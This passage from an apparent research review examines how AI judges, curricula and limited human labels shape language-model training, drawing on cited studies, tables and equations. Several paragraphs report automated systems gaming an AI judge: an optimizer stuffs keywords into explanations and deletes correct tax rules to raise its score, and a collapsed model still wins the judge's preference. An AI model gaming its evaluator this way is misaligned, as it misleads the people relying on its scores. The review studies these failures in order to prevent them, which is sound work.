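The size of this bias is hard to measure, because a strong judge's answers may deserve the high scores it gives them. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compares a judge's scores for its own answers with trusted reference judgements of them. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) uses a stricter test, because a judge may approve a wrong answer just because the question is too hard for it. The test checks whether a judge prefers its own wrong answers more than it prefers the wrong answers of an equally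 capable model. The bias also varies a lot. In *UDA* (2025), self-preference on one benchmark ranged from −38% to +90% relative to other judges, so some models underrate themselves.

Adding more AI judges won't remove a bias that all of them share, so a panel of them could agree closely and still be wrong. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) had AI judges and people rate the same samples of model behaviour. The AI ratings tended to agree with what the models reported about themselves, while the human ratings did not. When judging how wordy an answer was, the AI judges also relied much more on its raw length, with a correlation of 0.87 compared with 0.44 for people.

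When a system is optimized for a judge's score, a single error can do lasting damage. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes an AI system that reviewed contracts. An optimizer kept rewriting the system's instructions to raise its score from an AI judge. Human reviewers had supplied the reference labels, but a software bug reversed some of them, so a contract without required tax clauses counted as acceptable. When the system correctly flagged the missing clauses, the judge marked this as a mistake, and the optimizer deleted the tax rules from the instructions.

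In another case, the judge gave too much weight to certain keywords. The optimizer added them to every explanation, and the pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, although the system got no better at finding problems. This is one engineer's account, and the changes were to written instructions, not to a model's weights. But the first case shows how a few corrupted human labels, followed by automated feedback, can remove behaviour that was already correct.

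### When a student outperforms its teacher

AI labels can also produce a model that is better than the one that wrote them. Burns and colleagues introduced a test of this in 2023, called weak-to-strong generalization. As *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) describes it, researchers first train a small model on true labels. They use it to label new examples, then train a larger model on these weak labels. Finally, they train another copy of the larger model on true labels to see how well it could have done. The result is the share of the performance gap that the student recovers:

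$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak teacher}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{weak teacher}}$$

If the teacher scores 60%, the student 72% and the ceiling model 80%, the student has recovered 60% of the gap.

A student model can become more accurate than its teacher if pretraining has already taught it most of what the task requires. The labels then only need to indicate which of that knowledge is relevant. Suppose a teacher labels 75 of 100 examples correctly, and 20 of its 25 mistakes come from a preference for confident answers, while the other five are random. A student that learns every pattern in the labels but none of the random mistakes would score 80%. If all 25 mistakes were random, the same student could score 100%.

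Later work has repeated the basic result and found its limits. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories* (2025) extended it to interactive tasks, where the student consistently beat its teacher and recovered up to 39.4% of the ceiling model's performance. *Trust Functions* (2026) notes that students trained on weak labels usually remain worse than models trained on true ones. It also cites evidence that confident, wrong labels can make training fail entirely when the new examples differ from those the teacher learned from.

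Theory also suggests caution. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) proves that, in its simplified setting, brief training on biased weak labels doesn't lead to the right answer, however many labels there are. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) finds that the student's advantage can disappear when teachers and examples contain misleading patterns, such as a feature that happens to accompany the right answer, and proposes a correction. A preference for confident answers is one such pattern.

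None of this research tests feedback order, but it shows that a model first trained on feedback from a weak AI judge can still end up more capable than the judge. It also suggests that human labellers can be the weak teacher. A model that already knows more than they do may learn what they want without copying all their mistakes, provided the mistakes don't follow a pattern that is easy to learn.

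### Finding a concept without human labels

Some researchers use no human labels at all. The method in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) searches for a set of true-or-false labels that are logically consistent and that the model can easily predict from one another. On a task where pretrained models outperform people, it reached 80% accuracy, the same as training on true labels, compared with an estimated 60% for five human annotators. Prompting the model with the annotators' labels worked less well than using no human labels.

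This can work only if the intended concept is already prominent in the model. To show this limit, the researchers invented a person who prefers any poem that mentions the sun. They asked the model which of two poems was better, without explaining this preference. The method failed because nothing in the model connects good poetry with the word "sun". A few labelled examples would have provided the missing information.

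The harder case is when the model knows a concept well but a more prominent one competes with it. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested this with political statements that were true or false and leaned left or right. They asked the model to sort the statements by truth in one version and by political leaning in the other. Most methods sorted by leaning in both. Extra punctuation, or a note that a character agreed with one of the solutions, also lowered accuracy on maths problems.

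Two other conditions caused trouble. Some methods assume that true and false examples are about equally common, but a developer looking for malicious code will have mostly harmless examples. Methods can also give confident labels to questions that have no definite answer, such as which political values are right. Canavan and colleagues found that no technique worked reliably under all of these conditions. Combining several sets of labels, or adding human labels from an easier task, helped only partly.

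Consistency among labels is therefore only weak evidence that they are correct. Labels based on whether an answer sounds confident can be just as perfectly consistent as labels based on whether it is correct, and the method will tend to find whichever concept is more prominent. An early stage of human feedback might make correctness more prominent, but it could instead make confidence more prominent if the human labels reward it. No study covered here tested either possibility.

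### When human checks can break the loop

A developer can estimate in advance whether AI feedback is likely to help by having people label a random sample of questions, then comparing their labels with the AI judge's labels and the model's own answers. The developer needs to check which questions the judge and the model each get wrong, because overall accuracy doesn't show whether they share errors. If each gets 40 of 200 questions wrong, they should both be wrong on about 8 by chance. If they are both wrong on 30, they share many of their errors, and training will probably strengthen those errors. AI feedback is more likely to help if the judge is right on most kinds of question and its mistakes have nothing obvious in common, even if there are quite a few of them. People should label the sample before they see the judge's verdicts, so that the verdicts don't influence their labels.

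Outside checks work best before the model trains on wrong labels. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that the majority answer is wrong much more often on harder problems, and uses external tools to check answers before the majority vote determines the reward. People can check answers that tools can't, but it matters which questions they choose. In *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026), correcting a limited number of wrong labels prevented collapse only when researchers picked the labels whose correction would change the training signal most.

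The majority-vote illustration shows why timing can matter as well. Suppose that in every round people give correct labels to a random share $h$ of the questions, and the majority vote labels the rest. If the model learns equally well from both, its accuracy after a round is

$$h + (1-h)\,M(p)$$

The outcome from a 40% start depends on how much people check and when they begin.

| Share of questions that people label | When they begin | Result |
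|---|---|---|
| 10% | First round | Accuracy falls and settles near 11% |
| 15% | First round | Accuracy passes 50% in the fourth round and keeps rising |
| 15% | Second round | Accuracy falls and settles near 20% |
| 20% | Any round | Accuracy rises towards 100% |

If people check 15% of the questions, the model recovers, but if they start one round later, it never does, however long the checks continue. These figures depend on the assumptions, including that people are always right and that the model applies what it learns evenly to every question. But they show that the same rate of human checking can succeed if it starts early and fail if it starts later.

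Waiting also worsens the sampling problem described earlier. If people only compare the model's own answers in groups of eight, 98% of groups contain at least one right answer when the model is 40% accurate. After three rounds of the unchecked loop, only 33% of groups do, and after four, fewer than 1% do. By then people would have to write the right answers themselves.

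## Does it help to train on easy cases before hard ones?

Starting with easy cases can help when training is short or many labels are wrong, and it clearly helped in one experiment with AI comparisons. But easy cases often fit several rules, so a model trained on them may learn a different rule from the one intended for hard cases. The experiments below vary the order or difficulty of examples, but not the order of human and AI feedback.

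### How a curriculum works

In 2009, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed training neural networks on easy examples first, roughly as schools teach children. They argued that this order, which they called a curriculum, guides a network towards better solutions. *When Do Curricula Work?* (Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur, 2020) describes the usual way to build a curriculum. A scoring function assigns each example a difficulty, such as the loss of an already trained model on it. A pacing function $g(t)$ sets how many of the easiest examples are available at step $t$, and training draws from these at random.

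The simplest pacing function grows in a straight line:

$$g(t) = \min\left\{N,\;\; bN + (1-b)N\,\frac{t}{aT}\right\}$$

There are $N$ examples and $T$ training steps. A share $b$ of the examples is available at the start, and all of them are available after a fraction $a$ of training. Suppose a developer has 10,000 comparisons and trains for 1,000 steps of ten comparisons each, with $b = 0.2$ and $a = 0.8$.

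| Step | Comparisons available |
|---|---|
| 0 | Easiest 2,000 |
| 400 | Easiest 6,000 |
| 800 to 1,000 | All 10,000 |

On average, this schedule uses each of the easiest 2,000 comparisons about 1.8 times and the very hardest about 0.2 times. Ordinary training of the same length would use each comparison once. This kind of curriculum therefore changes how much the model trains on each example as well as when, so any benefit isn't necessarily due to the order. Sam and colleagues' comparison of start times for safety data has the same problem.

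Wu and colleagues trained more than 25,000 image classifiers to find out when curricula help. On two standard datasets, they tried 180 pacing functions, which set how quickly images are added to the training set. They tested these with the easiest images added first, the hardest first, and in random order. The best of so many runs will look good partly by luck, so they compared it with the best of a similar number of ordinary runs. With a normal amount of training, no order was significantly better than ordinary training.

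One possible reason is that networks already learn in a particular order without a curriculum. Under ordinary training, networks of similar design learned the images in much the same order. Showing the easy images first barely changed this order, but showing the hard ones first did change it.

But when Wu and colleagues cut training from 17,600 steps to 1,760 or 352, easy-first training did best, and its advantage grew as training got shorter. At 352 steps, even the random order beat ordinary training, so part of the gain came from concentrating on a small set of images.

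Easy-first training also won by a large margin when the researchers scrambled 20% to 80% of the labels. But with 20% and 60% of the labels scrambled, the best schedules never used the mislabelled images. In those cases the difficulty score helped by filtering out bad labels, and the order of the remaining images may not have mattered.

Both conditions could hold for human feedback. Human labels are expensive, so a stage that uses only them may have to be short. Human labels can also be noisy. In the RLTHF experiments described earlier, a quarter of the human labels in one dataset conflicted with a reward model trained on all of them. But the wrong labels in the image experiments were random. If people consistently prefer confident answers even when they are worse, a model can easily predict those mistakes. A difficulty score based on a model's loss would then rate them as easy, and the curriculum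 would use them early and often.

### Easy comparisons first in AI feedback

Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Curriculum-RLAIF*, tested a curriculum on reward models that learn from AI feedback. A comparison is easy in their sense if one answer is much better than the other. They controlled this through the way they produced the answers, using a quarter of the prompts for each of four stages:

1. an answer from a model told to write well, against one from the same model told to write badly
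2. an ordinary answer against a deliberately bad one
3. a deliberately good answer against an ordinary one
4. two ordinary answers, compared by a larger model

Only the fourth stage needed a judge, because the instructions to the writer determined the labels in the other three. These labels were sometimes wrong. When GPT-4o checked the second and third kinds of pair, it preferred the answer labeled worse in 11–15% of pairs from the smallest writer and 1–3% from the largest.

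Lin and colleagues trained a reward model in each order and used each one for reinforcement learning. GPT-4o then judged how often the resulting model's answers beat the original model's. The table gives the results for Llama-3-8B.

| Training of the reward model | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Summarization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four stages, easy to hard | 93% | 95% | 92% |
| Four stages, shuffled | 86% | 87% | 85% |
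| Four stages, hard to easy | 80% | 82% | 81% |
| Ordinary answers only, no curriculum | 88% | 90% | 85% |

The first three rows use the same data in different sequences, so the differences between them are evidence that order matters within AI feedback. The easy-first and hard-first orders differ by 11 to 13 points, while repeated runs in the main experiment varied by at most four. The ranking was the same for a smaller model, Gemma-1-2B. In the wrong order, the more varied data did no better than ordinary pairs alone.

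The benefit may come from the last stage rather than from starting easy. The best order ends with ordinary answers, which are the most like the answers the reward model has to score during reinforcement learning, so a recency effect would produce the same ranking. Keeping the fourth stage last and shuffling the other three would separate the two explanations. Lin and colleagues also moved whole stages but never shuffled all the individual pairs together, so we don't know whether the curriculum beats ordinary training on the same pool.

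The best order also put the least reliable labels last. In a preliminary test on summaries, the larger model judged pairs less accurately when people had been less certain about them. If the last stage has the most influence, putting these labels last should have made the results worse, so the benefit of realistic answers may have outweighed the noise in their labels.

### Adding one objective at a time

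A curriculum can also order the qualities a model should learn. In *STAGE* (August 2026), Tong, Zhang and colleagues had an AI judge score answers on 15 qualities, such as accuracy, candour and creativity. Reinforcement learning began with one quality and added the others one at a time, keeping the earlier ones in the reward. Training added the next quality once recent scores on the current ones had stayed close to their best, or after 100 steps if they had not.

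The order came from a trial run of 50 steps with all 15 qualities. Each quality got a difficulty score

$$d_i = \tfrac{1}{2}(1-\hat g_i) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\hat\sigma_i$$

where $\hat g_i$ is how much the quality improved during the trial and $\hat\sigma_i$ is how much its score fluctuated, both rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Unlike most curricula, this one put the hardest first. Creativity, reasoning and handling numbers came early, while helpfulness and ethical compliance came late.

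The researchers tested the parts of the method on Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, and averaged the results over 16 benchmarks.

| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Before training | 32.8 |
| Extra weight on the weakest qualities | 38.1 |
| The same, plus waiting for stable scores | 42.2 |
| The same, plus the hard-to-easy order | 44.8 |

Training on a single overall score for all 15 qualities from the start scored 39.3, which is 5.5 points below the complete method. The chosen order accounts for only 2.6 points of the total gain, and each figure comes from a single run. Adding the order raised scores on three benchmarks by about ten points each and lowered the score on another by six.

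Tong and colleagues left random and reversed orders within their method to future work, so their results don't show that hard-first is better than easy-first. Even reversing the order wouldn't isolate its effect, because qualities added to the reward early stay in it longer and get more training.

The researchers did try both orders with a different method, which trains on one quality at a time and then drops it. The small model's average score fell to 6.6 with the easiest quality first and 5.2 with the hardest first. Llama-3-8B's average fell from 52.4 to 23.1 with the easiest first and 14.8 with the hardest first. Some of the small model's scores were far below what guessing would achieve on a two-way classification task, so it had probably stopped giving usable answers. The lower scores may show the danger of dropping earlier objectives, but they could also come from how the researchers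 adapted the method. They split the training data by its original source as a stand-in for the 15 qualities.

Curricula for DPO usually order pairs by how much the two answers differ. Tong and colleagues describe Curri-DPO, a 2024 method that starts with large differences in quality and moves on to small ones. Their adaptation of it paired a strong model's answers with those of progressively larger weak models. It scored 36.4 on the small model, but they didn't run it in reverse, so this result doesn't test order either.

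### Do lessons from easy cases carry over to hard ones?

The best argument for early human feedback is that people can label the cases they judge reliably, and a model trained on those labels can then judge cases that are too hard for people. This argument assumes easy-to-hard generalization, where training on easy cases improves performance on hard ones.

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, using competition maths problems with five levels of difficulty. They used labelled solutions only for levels 1 to 3, which they treated as easy. The team trained a reward model to judge each step of a solution, then used it to score attempts at problems of all levels. They expected this to work because checking a solution is often easier than finding one.

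A vote weighted by the reward model's scores beat a simple majority vote, and by more on the harder problems. The same approach worked for programming. Using a reward model trained only on introductory problems to choose the best of 16 programs, instead of taking a single one, raised the share of interview-level problems solved from 3.3% to 10.7%.

The reward model was much less effective when used for training. In the version with human labels for each step, reinforcement learning raised accuracy on easy maths problems from 28.2% to 45.4%, but on hard ones only from 12.2% to 14.9%, or about seven more hard problems in a test of 500. The model may have produced too few correct solutions to hard problems for the reward model to reinforce, which is the sampling problem described earlier.

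Transfer also seems to weaken as the gap in difficulty grows. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, rated questions by how thousands of language models had done on them. They used the Rasch model, a standard tool in educational testing:

$$P(\text{model } j \text{ answers question } i \text{ correctly}) = \sigma(\theta_j - \beta_i)$$

Here $\theta_j$ is the model's ability, $\beta_i$ is the question's difficulty, and $\sigma$ is the same function as in the Bradley-Terry model. So a model has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly when its ability equals the question's difficulty.

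Kordi and colleagues split each of six datasets into ten difficulty levels and used SFT to train seven models on one level at a time. Training helped most on neighbouring levels. When the training and test levels were far apart in either direction, accuracy sometimes fell below its pre-training-run level. Some levels had only 100 or so examples, so a lack of data may explain part of the weak transfer. Kordi and colleagues trained models to answer questions, while Sun and colleagues' more encouraging results came from a model that judged answers.

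Questions that people find easy aren't always easy for models. The number of reasoning steps in a solution correlated with difficulty for models at 0.49 on one maths dataset and −0.08 on another. Kordi and colleagues suggest this is one reason earlier studies, which often relied on human ratings, found better transfer from easy to hard. The "easy" sets in those studies probably included questions that were hard for models. If so, labels on cases that people find easy could also cover some that are hard for the model, which would favour using human feedback early.

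### When easy cases fit the wrong rule

Higher accuracy on hard cases doesn't guarantee that the model has learned the intended concept. Canavan and colleagues tested this more directly with a probe, a simple classifier that uses a model's internal activations as input. They trained the probe on true and false statements about which of two numbers is larger, then used it to classify harder material by truth or safety.

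The probe sometimes transferred well. With Llama-3.1-70B, it ranked a safe sequence of computer commands above a malicious one 87% of the time. Methods without labels did worse when nearly all their training examples were safe. With the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama, the probe was only 67% accurate.

But easy labels gave little protection against the competing features described earlier. Even when the prompt was about truth, the probe sorted political statements more by leaning than by truth, as did most methods without labels. On maths problems, a character's agreement with one solution lowered most methods' accuracy by more than ten points, while extra punctuation lowered it by less than five and a change of tense by less than two. Statements about numbers have no political leaning and no character who agrees with them, so the easy labels contained no evidence against following either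 feature. The study used probes and prompts, so fine-tuning on the same labels might give different results.

Comparisons between honest and confident answers have the same weakness. If people label only easy pairs, in which the more honest answer is also the more confident one, a reward model can get every pair right by learning to favour confidence. If that model then judged the harder pairs, it would reinforce the mistake, and people wouldn't see it because they hadn't labelled those pairs.

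The problem with these easy cases is that they don't separate the two rules. Other easy cases do, such as the pair of answers about the South African president, and an early set of human labels could deliberately include many of these. A small share might be enough, as it was in the experiment with the AI clerk.

An experiment on this use of early human feedback would have to separate the effect of the judge from the effect of difficulty. If people label the easy pairs and an AI judge labels the hard ones, reversing the stages changes both who labels the last pairs and how hard they are. A second pair of runs, in the same two orders but with AI labels on every pair, would show how much of the difference comes from difficulty alone.

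## Where and when should a limited number of human labels be spent?

A small share of human labels should probably be collected early, on a broad sample of cases, and most of the rest during training, on answers the AI seems to have labeled wrong. There is better evidence for choosing carefully which answers get the later labels than for any particular split between early and late. The experiments below vary the number of expensive labels and which examples receive them. None of them swaps the order of human and AI feedback, and most use known answers or a strong AI judge in place of people.

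### Many weak labels or a few good ones?

In *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, Mallen and Belrose (2024) studied how to divide a budget between accurate labels and weak ones, which are cheaper but often wrong. They priced accurate labels at $1 each and weak ones at $0.10. The accurate labels were the correct answers to yes-or-no versions of standard language tests, and a small model, Qwen-1.5 0.5B, produced the weak ones. They trained a larger model, Llama-3 8B, on weak labels and then on accurate labels for different examples, using SFT both times.

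| Budget | Best share of weak labels | Accuracy | Accuracy if good labels go to uncertain examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| $17 | 100% | 60% | 60% |
| $65 | 100% | 70% | 70% |
| $257 | 90% | 77% | 79% |
| $1,025 | 30% | 82% | 82% |
| $4,097 | 0% | 87% | 87% |

A $65 budget is best spent on weak labels, because it can't buy enough of them for the model to learn all it can from them. At $257, the model has already learned most of what it can from weak labels, so good labels become worth their price. At $4,097, the developer can afford enough good labels to train the model fully and doesn't need weak ones.

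These shares are percentages of labels, not of money. A budget of $257 would buy about 1,220 weak labels for $122 and 135 good ones for $135, so the good labels take slightly more than half of the money. The best mix also isn't very precise. At $1,025, the best mix was 90% weak labels when choosing uncertain examples and 30% with ordinary training, yet both reached 82%.

The last column shows the results of a simple way of choosing examples. After the weak stage, the good labels go to the examples for which the model's probability of "yes" is closest to 50%. This gained two points at $257, about the size of the variation between random seeds, and nothing at the other budgets. The developer also has to pause training while waiting for the labels.

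Mallen and Belrose always put the weak labels first, although they could have used the same labels to test the reverse order or a shuffled mixture. A recency effect would favour their order, because the accurate labels come last, but we can't tell from their results whether it affected them.

Stronger models needed fewer good labels. On a test of general knowledge, 256 or 1,024 good labels didn't reliably bring out what Llama-3 8B knew, but they brought out most of what Llama-3 70B knew. GPT-4o-mini reached 92% with only ten examples, the fewest that OpenAI's training service accepted. In such cases, the model mainly learns from the labels which of its existing knowledge to use. A short early stage of human feedback may be enough for this if the model already has the relevant concept. However, a preference for honest over confident answers could be harder to convey than how to answer a school-style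 test.

### What a label costs and what it is worth

In 2024, Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labels were more than ten times cheaper than human ones. The 2026 prices from Banerjee and colleagues are $1.30 for a human label and about one cent for an AI label, which makes AI labels about 130 times cheaper. The two estimates cover different tasks, so they don't measure a trend exactly. Human comparisons that need an expert would cost far more than $1.30.

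A theorem from Xu, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *COACT*, helps to show when the extra cost is worthwhile. It assumes that human labels are always right and that AI labels are wrong at random with probability $\varepsilon$, which is below one half. Let $N_H$ and $N_A$ be the numbers of human and AI labels, and let the shortfall be how far the trained model is from the best possible one. Then

$$\frac{\text{shortfall with human labels only}}{\text{shortfall with both}} \;\ge\; \sqrt{1 + \frac{N_A(1-2\varepsilon)^2}{N_H}}$$

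If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the AI labels are wrong, each one effectively counts as $(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ of a perfect label. It takes four AI labels to match one human label when a quarter of the AI labels are wrong, and 25 when 40% are wrong.

If AI labeling errors are random and a human label costs ten times as much as an AI label, human labels would be the better purchase only if more than 34% of the AI labels were wrong. If a human label costs 130 times as much, more than 45% of the AI labels would have to be wrong, which is close to guessing. So at current prices, random errors almost never justify paying for human labels.

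The argument for human labels depends on systematic errors, which the theorem does not cover and more AI labels would repeat. Such errors probably affected Mallen and Belrose's experiments, because the small model's labels stopped being useful once the budget was large enough. If the errors had been random, the ten-to-one price difference would have kept those labels attractive at any budget. A developer should therefore use human labels where the AI judge's errors follow a pattern, which requires a way to find those places.

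### Active learning and the cold-start problem

Active learning means choosing which examples to have labelled by how much the model is likely to learn from them. An obvious rule is to ask about whatever the model is least sure of. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, show how this can waste labels. Suppose a reward model has estimated the difference in score between two answers for each of two pairs:

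| Pair | Estimated difference | Margin of error | Margin minus difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

Pair A has the larger margin of error, but its true difference is probably between 0.5 and 3.5, which is enough to tell which answer the reward model rates higher. For pair B, the range is −0.4 to 0.8, so either answer could be better. Zhao and Jun's rule selects the pair with the highest value in the last column, so the human is asked to label B.

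In one theoretical case, the choice of rule makes a large difference. Suppose there are 100 unrelated preferences, 99 clear (a score difference of 1) and one nearly tied (a difference of 0.1). Ignoring constants and slowly growing terms, a rule that uses only the margin of error needs about $100/0.1^2 = 10{,}000$ labels to get every preference right, while Zhao and Jun's rule needs about $100 + 1/0.1^2 = 200$.

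Getting every pair right isn't always worth the labels it takes, though. When two answers' scores differ by 0.1, people choose the better one only 52.5% of the time. Distinguishing that from an even split would take about 1,500 labels on that one pair, and the two answers are nearly equally good anyway. The theory also treats all human errors as random.

Rules like this have a cold-start problem because they need a rough estimate of people's preferences, and at the start there isn't one. A new reward model's uncertainty is a poor guide to what people should label, since it may be high for everything or low for no good reason. Zhao and Jun's main algorithm therefore begins with a warm-up that chooses comparisons to cover the range of cases, without using any estimate of people's preferences.

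The best examples to label may also change as labels accumulate. In *Active Learning on a Budget* (2022), Hacohen, Dekel and Weinshall found that image classifiers learned most from typical examples when labels were few, and from examples they were uncertain about when labels were plentiful. A typical example resembles many others, so the model can learn something about all of them from its label. Unusual examples are more useful once the model has learned the common cases. For human feedback, this suggests starting with ordinary prompts and moving to difficult ones later. The experiments had only one source of labels, so they don't show whether AI labels should come in between.

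A developer can also get around the cold start by training a model on AI labels first, then using the model's uncertainty or its disagreements with the AI judge to decide what people should check. RLTHF and the last column of the budget table above are examples of this approach. It can miss mistakes that the judge makes consistently, so some human labels need to go to cases not flagged as doubtful.

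### Why two studies from 2026 disagree

Two studies of active learning for preference training seem to disagree. One found that carefully choosing which examples to label is rarely better than choosing at random, while the other found that it can make five-sixths of the data unnecessary.

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared an active rule for choosing answer pairs with random choice in online DPO, in which the model keeps writing new answers, an AI judge compares some of them, and the model trains on the results. The active rule first picked the prompts with the highest entropy, then took the pairs from these with the largest difference in $g$, the change in log-probability that DPO uses as a score. The tests covered four models of up to 7 billion parameters and several judges.

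Random selection gave a higher average win rate than active selection in 17 of the 27 combinations of task, judge and model. It also did better in all six combinations with GPT-5 models as judges. With GPT-5-mini judging harmlessness, for example, Qwen3-1.7B beat its starting version 85% of the time after random selection and 66% after active selection. Active selection also took about 20 times as long per cycle, 181 seconds compared with 9.

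Active selection sometimes prevented a collapse. On harmlessness, random selection lowered Gemma-2B's average benchmark score by 10 to 12 points with two of the judges because some runs failed badly, while active selection left the score almost unchanged. But on general instructions, some runs with active selection also collapsed, and the win rate didn't always reveal it. In one Gemma-2B run, all 16 sampled answers were empty by step 500, yet the judge still preferred the model to its starting version more than 70% of the time.

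In *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026), 30 models answered each prompt. A set of small reward models predicted a score for every answer, with a margin of error, and a selection rule chose two answers for an AI judge to compare. The reward models then trained on the new labels before the next batch. The researchers used each finished dataset to train an 8-billion-parameter model with DPO and, separately, a new reward model. The table gives the gains in percentage points.

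| Selection rule | Answers judged per prompt | DPO model, four benchmarks | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pair | 2 | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| Most uncertain pair (InfoMax) | 2 | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Two answers likely to be the best (DTS) | 2 | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| Large predicted gap (DRTS) | 2 | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| Large predicted gap (DeltaUCB) | 2 | 12.0 | 33.9 |
| Best and worst of all 30 (MaxMin) | 30 | 11.1 | 31.8 |
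| Large Qwen model against a small one (DeltaQwen) | 0 | 13.7 | 10.0 |

DRTS and DeltaUCB, the researchers' own rules for choosing pairs, are both meant to pair a good answer with a much worse one. DPO did better with 5,000 to 10,000 of these pairs than with 60,000 random pairs. Reward models needed about 40,000 pairs to do as well as they did with the full dataset.

The range of available answers probably explains most of the disagreement. Both studies favoured pairs with a large predicted gap, but Oh and colleagues could choose only among several answers from one model, which tend to be similar, while Melikidze and colleagues could pair a strong model's answer with a weak one's. The quality of the predictions also differed. In online DPO, $g$ starts at zero for every answer, so the active rule has no gaps to compare at first (the cold-start problem again). Melikidze and colleagues used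 separate reward models trained on all the labels collected so far.

The success of *ActiveUltraFeedback* doesn't show where human labels are most useful. When one answer is clearly better, the judge's verdict is easy to predict and adds little. DeltaQwen uses no judge and assumes that the larger model's answer is better, yet it produced the best DPO result. The benefit came from building pairs with a clear contrast, and AI feedback is well suited to this. DeltaQwen's poor reward model suggests that such pairs alone don't teach a model to judge a wide range of answers.

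Human labels probably add more on close pairs and on pairs where the AI judge may be biased. The InfoMax row supports this only weakly. Training on uncertain pairs instead of random ones made the reward model 1.9 points better, just under the 2-point difference that Melikidze and colleagues treat as significant, but made the DPO model worse.

Active selection is slow, but that also matters less with human labels. Assuming a GPU rents for $3 an hour, the extra 172 seconds that Oh and colleagues report would add about 14 cents to a cycle. That is the price of about 14 AI labels at one cent each, but less than the price of one human comparison.

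### Buying correct answers during training

Human labels could also interrupt the majority-vote training described earlier. *When Self-Belief Misleads* measures which answers are most worth buying. GRPO gives each sampled answer an advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If $A$ is the list of advantages under the true answer and $\tilde A$ is the list under the majority vote, the value of a correction is the distance between them:

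$$s = \lVert A - \tilde A \rVert_2$$

Here is what this gives for eight sampled answers, when five of them agree.

| The five answers that agree | The other three | Value of a correct label |
|---|---|---|
| Right | All wrong | 0 |
| Wrong | All wrong | 2.83 |
| Wrong | Two right, one wrong | 5.28 |
| Wrong | All right | 5.66 |

A correct label changes nothing in the first row. In the second, it stops the model from learning a wrong answer, but there is no right answer to reward. A label is most valuable when the model has produced the right answer but the majority answer is wrong. Training on wrong majority answers makes right answers rarer, which is another reason not to delay human correction.

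The developer can't calculate $s$ before buying the label, so the method, CARE, estimates it. One small classifier predicts whether the majority answer is right, using the spread of answers, their lengths and the model's internal activations. CARE keeps the majority labels that this classifier rates most likely to be right, and gives less weight to those with lower ratings. A second classifier estimates $s$ for the remaining questions. CARE buys correct answers where the estimate is highest, drops the other questions, and trains both classifiers on the answers it buys.

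The table gives average accuracy on six maths benchmarks when the developer can buy answers to 20% of the questions.

| Labels | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority votes only | 23.2% | 32.0% | 36.5% |
| 20% bought at random | 22.9% | 32.2% | 35.5% |
| 20% bought where votes are most divided | 22.5% | 31.5% | 36.9% |
| 20% bought by CARE | 25.7% | 37.1% | 43.6% |
| All correct answers | 26.7% | 41.1% | 44.6% |

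Getting correct answers for a random fifth of the questions worked about as well as getting none, since the model still trained on wrong majority labels for many of the other questions. The rival rules for choosing questions did better when the researchers dropped all the majority labels and trained only on the correct answers they had obtained. Much of CARE's advantage may therefore come from removing bad labels rather than from choosing the right questions. The labels were known answers to maths problems, and people's preferences may be harder to predict from the same signals.

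CoAct, the method behind the theorem above, also mixes labels from an outside checker with the model's own. In each of four rounds, the model answers every question eight times, and its most and least common answers form a pair. If the most common answer appears often enough, the model trains on the pair without a check. The outside checker reviews 300 pairs per round. Some come from the questions where the eight answers agree least, and the others come from questions with high agreement that are unlike those the model has already got right, as measured by its internal activations.

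The second group targets confident mistakes. By the fourth round, 83% of the confident pairs it selected on the GSM8K maths problems were wrong. Choosing the least consistent of the confident pairs found errors 70% of the time, and choosing at random found far fewer. GPT-5 checked the pairs and was given the correct answers, so the experiment didn't include human feedback.

Llama3-8B's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 23.5% to 43.6% with CoAct and to 34.6% with 300 random checks per round. Choosing better checks explains only a small part of the gap between the two methods. Xu and colleagues got 36.4% accuracy when they trained only on the checked pairs. Adding the unchecked pairs raised it to 41.2%, and adding new questions modelled on ones the model had already solved raised it to 43.6%.

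CoAct also took longer to beat random selection with the weaker of two models. On competition maths, Llama3-8B began at 4.6% accuracy. CoAct trailed random selection in the first round (8.5% against 11.4%) and the second, but finished ahead at 14.5% against 12.1%. Qwen3-4B began at 69.2%, and CoAct led from the first round. Xu and colleagues suggest that the weaker model's early answers were too unreliable to use as labels. If so, a weak model needs more outside feedback before it can usefully train on its own answers.

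### When the AI judge is biased

Careful selection of answer pairs can worsen the effect of an AI judge's bias. Suppose a judge favours long answers. In a random sample, the longer answer is sometimes better and sometimes worse, so the bias partly cancels out. If a selection rule happens to pick pairs in which the better answer is nearly always longer, a reward model can't distinguish a preference for quality from a preference for length in the judge's labels.

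Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges*, account for this when choosing comparisons. They treat an AI judge's choice as a mixture of human preference and the judge's own bias, and they estimate both. With one number for each, the useful information in a set of comparisons is

$$I = A - \frac{C^2}{D}$$

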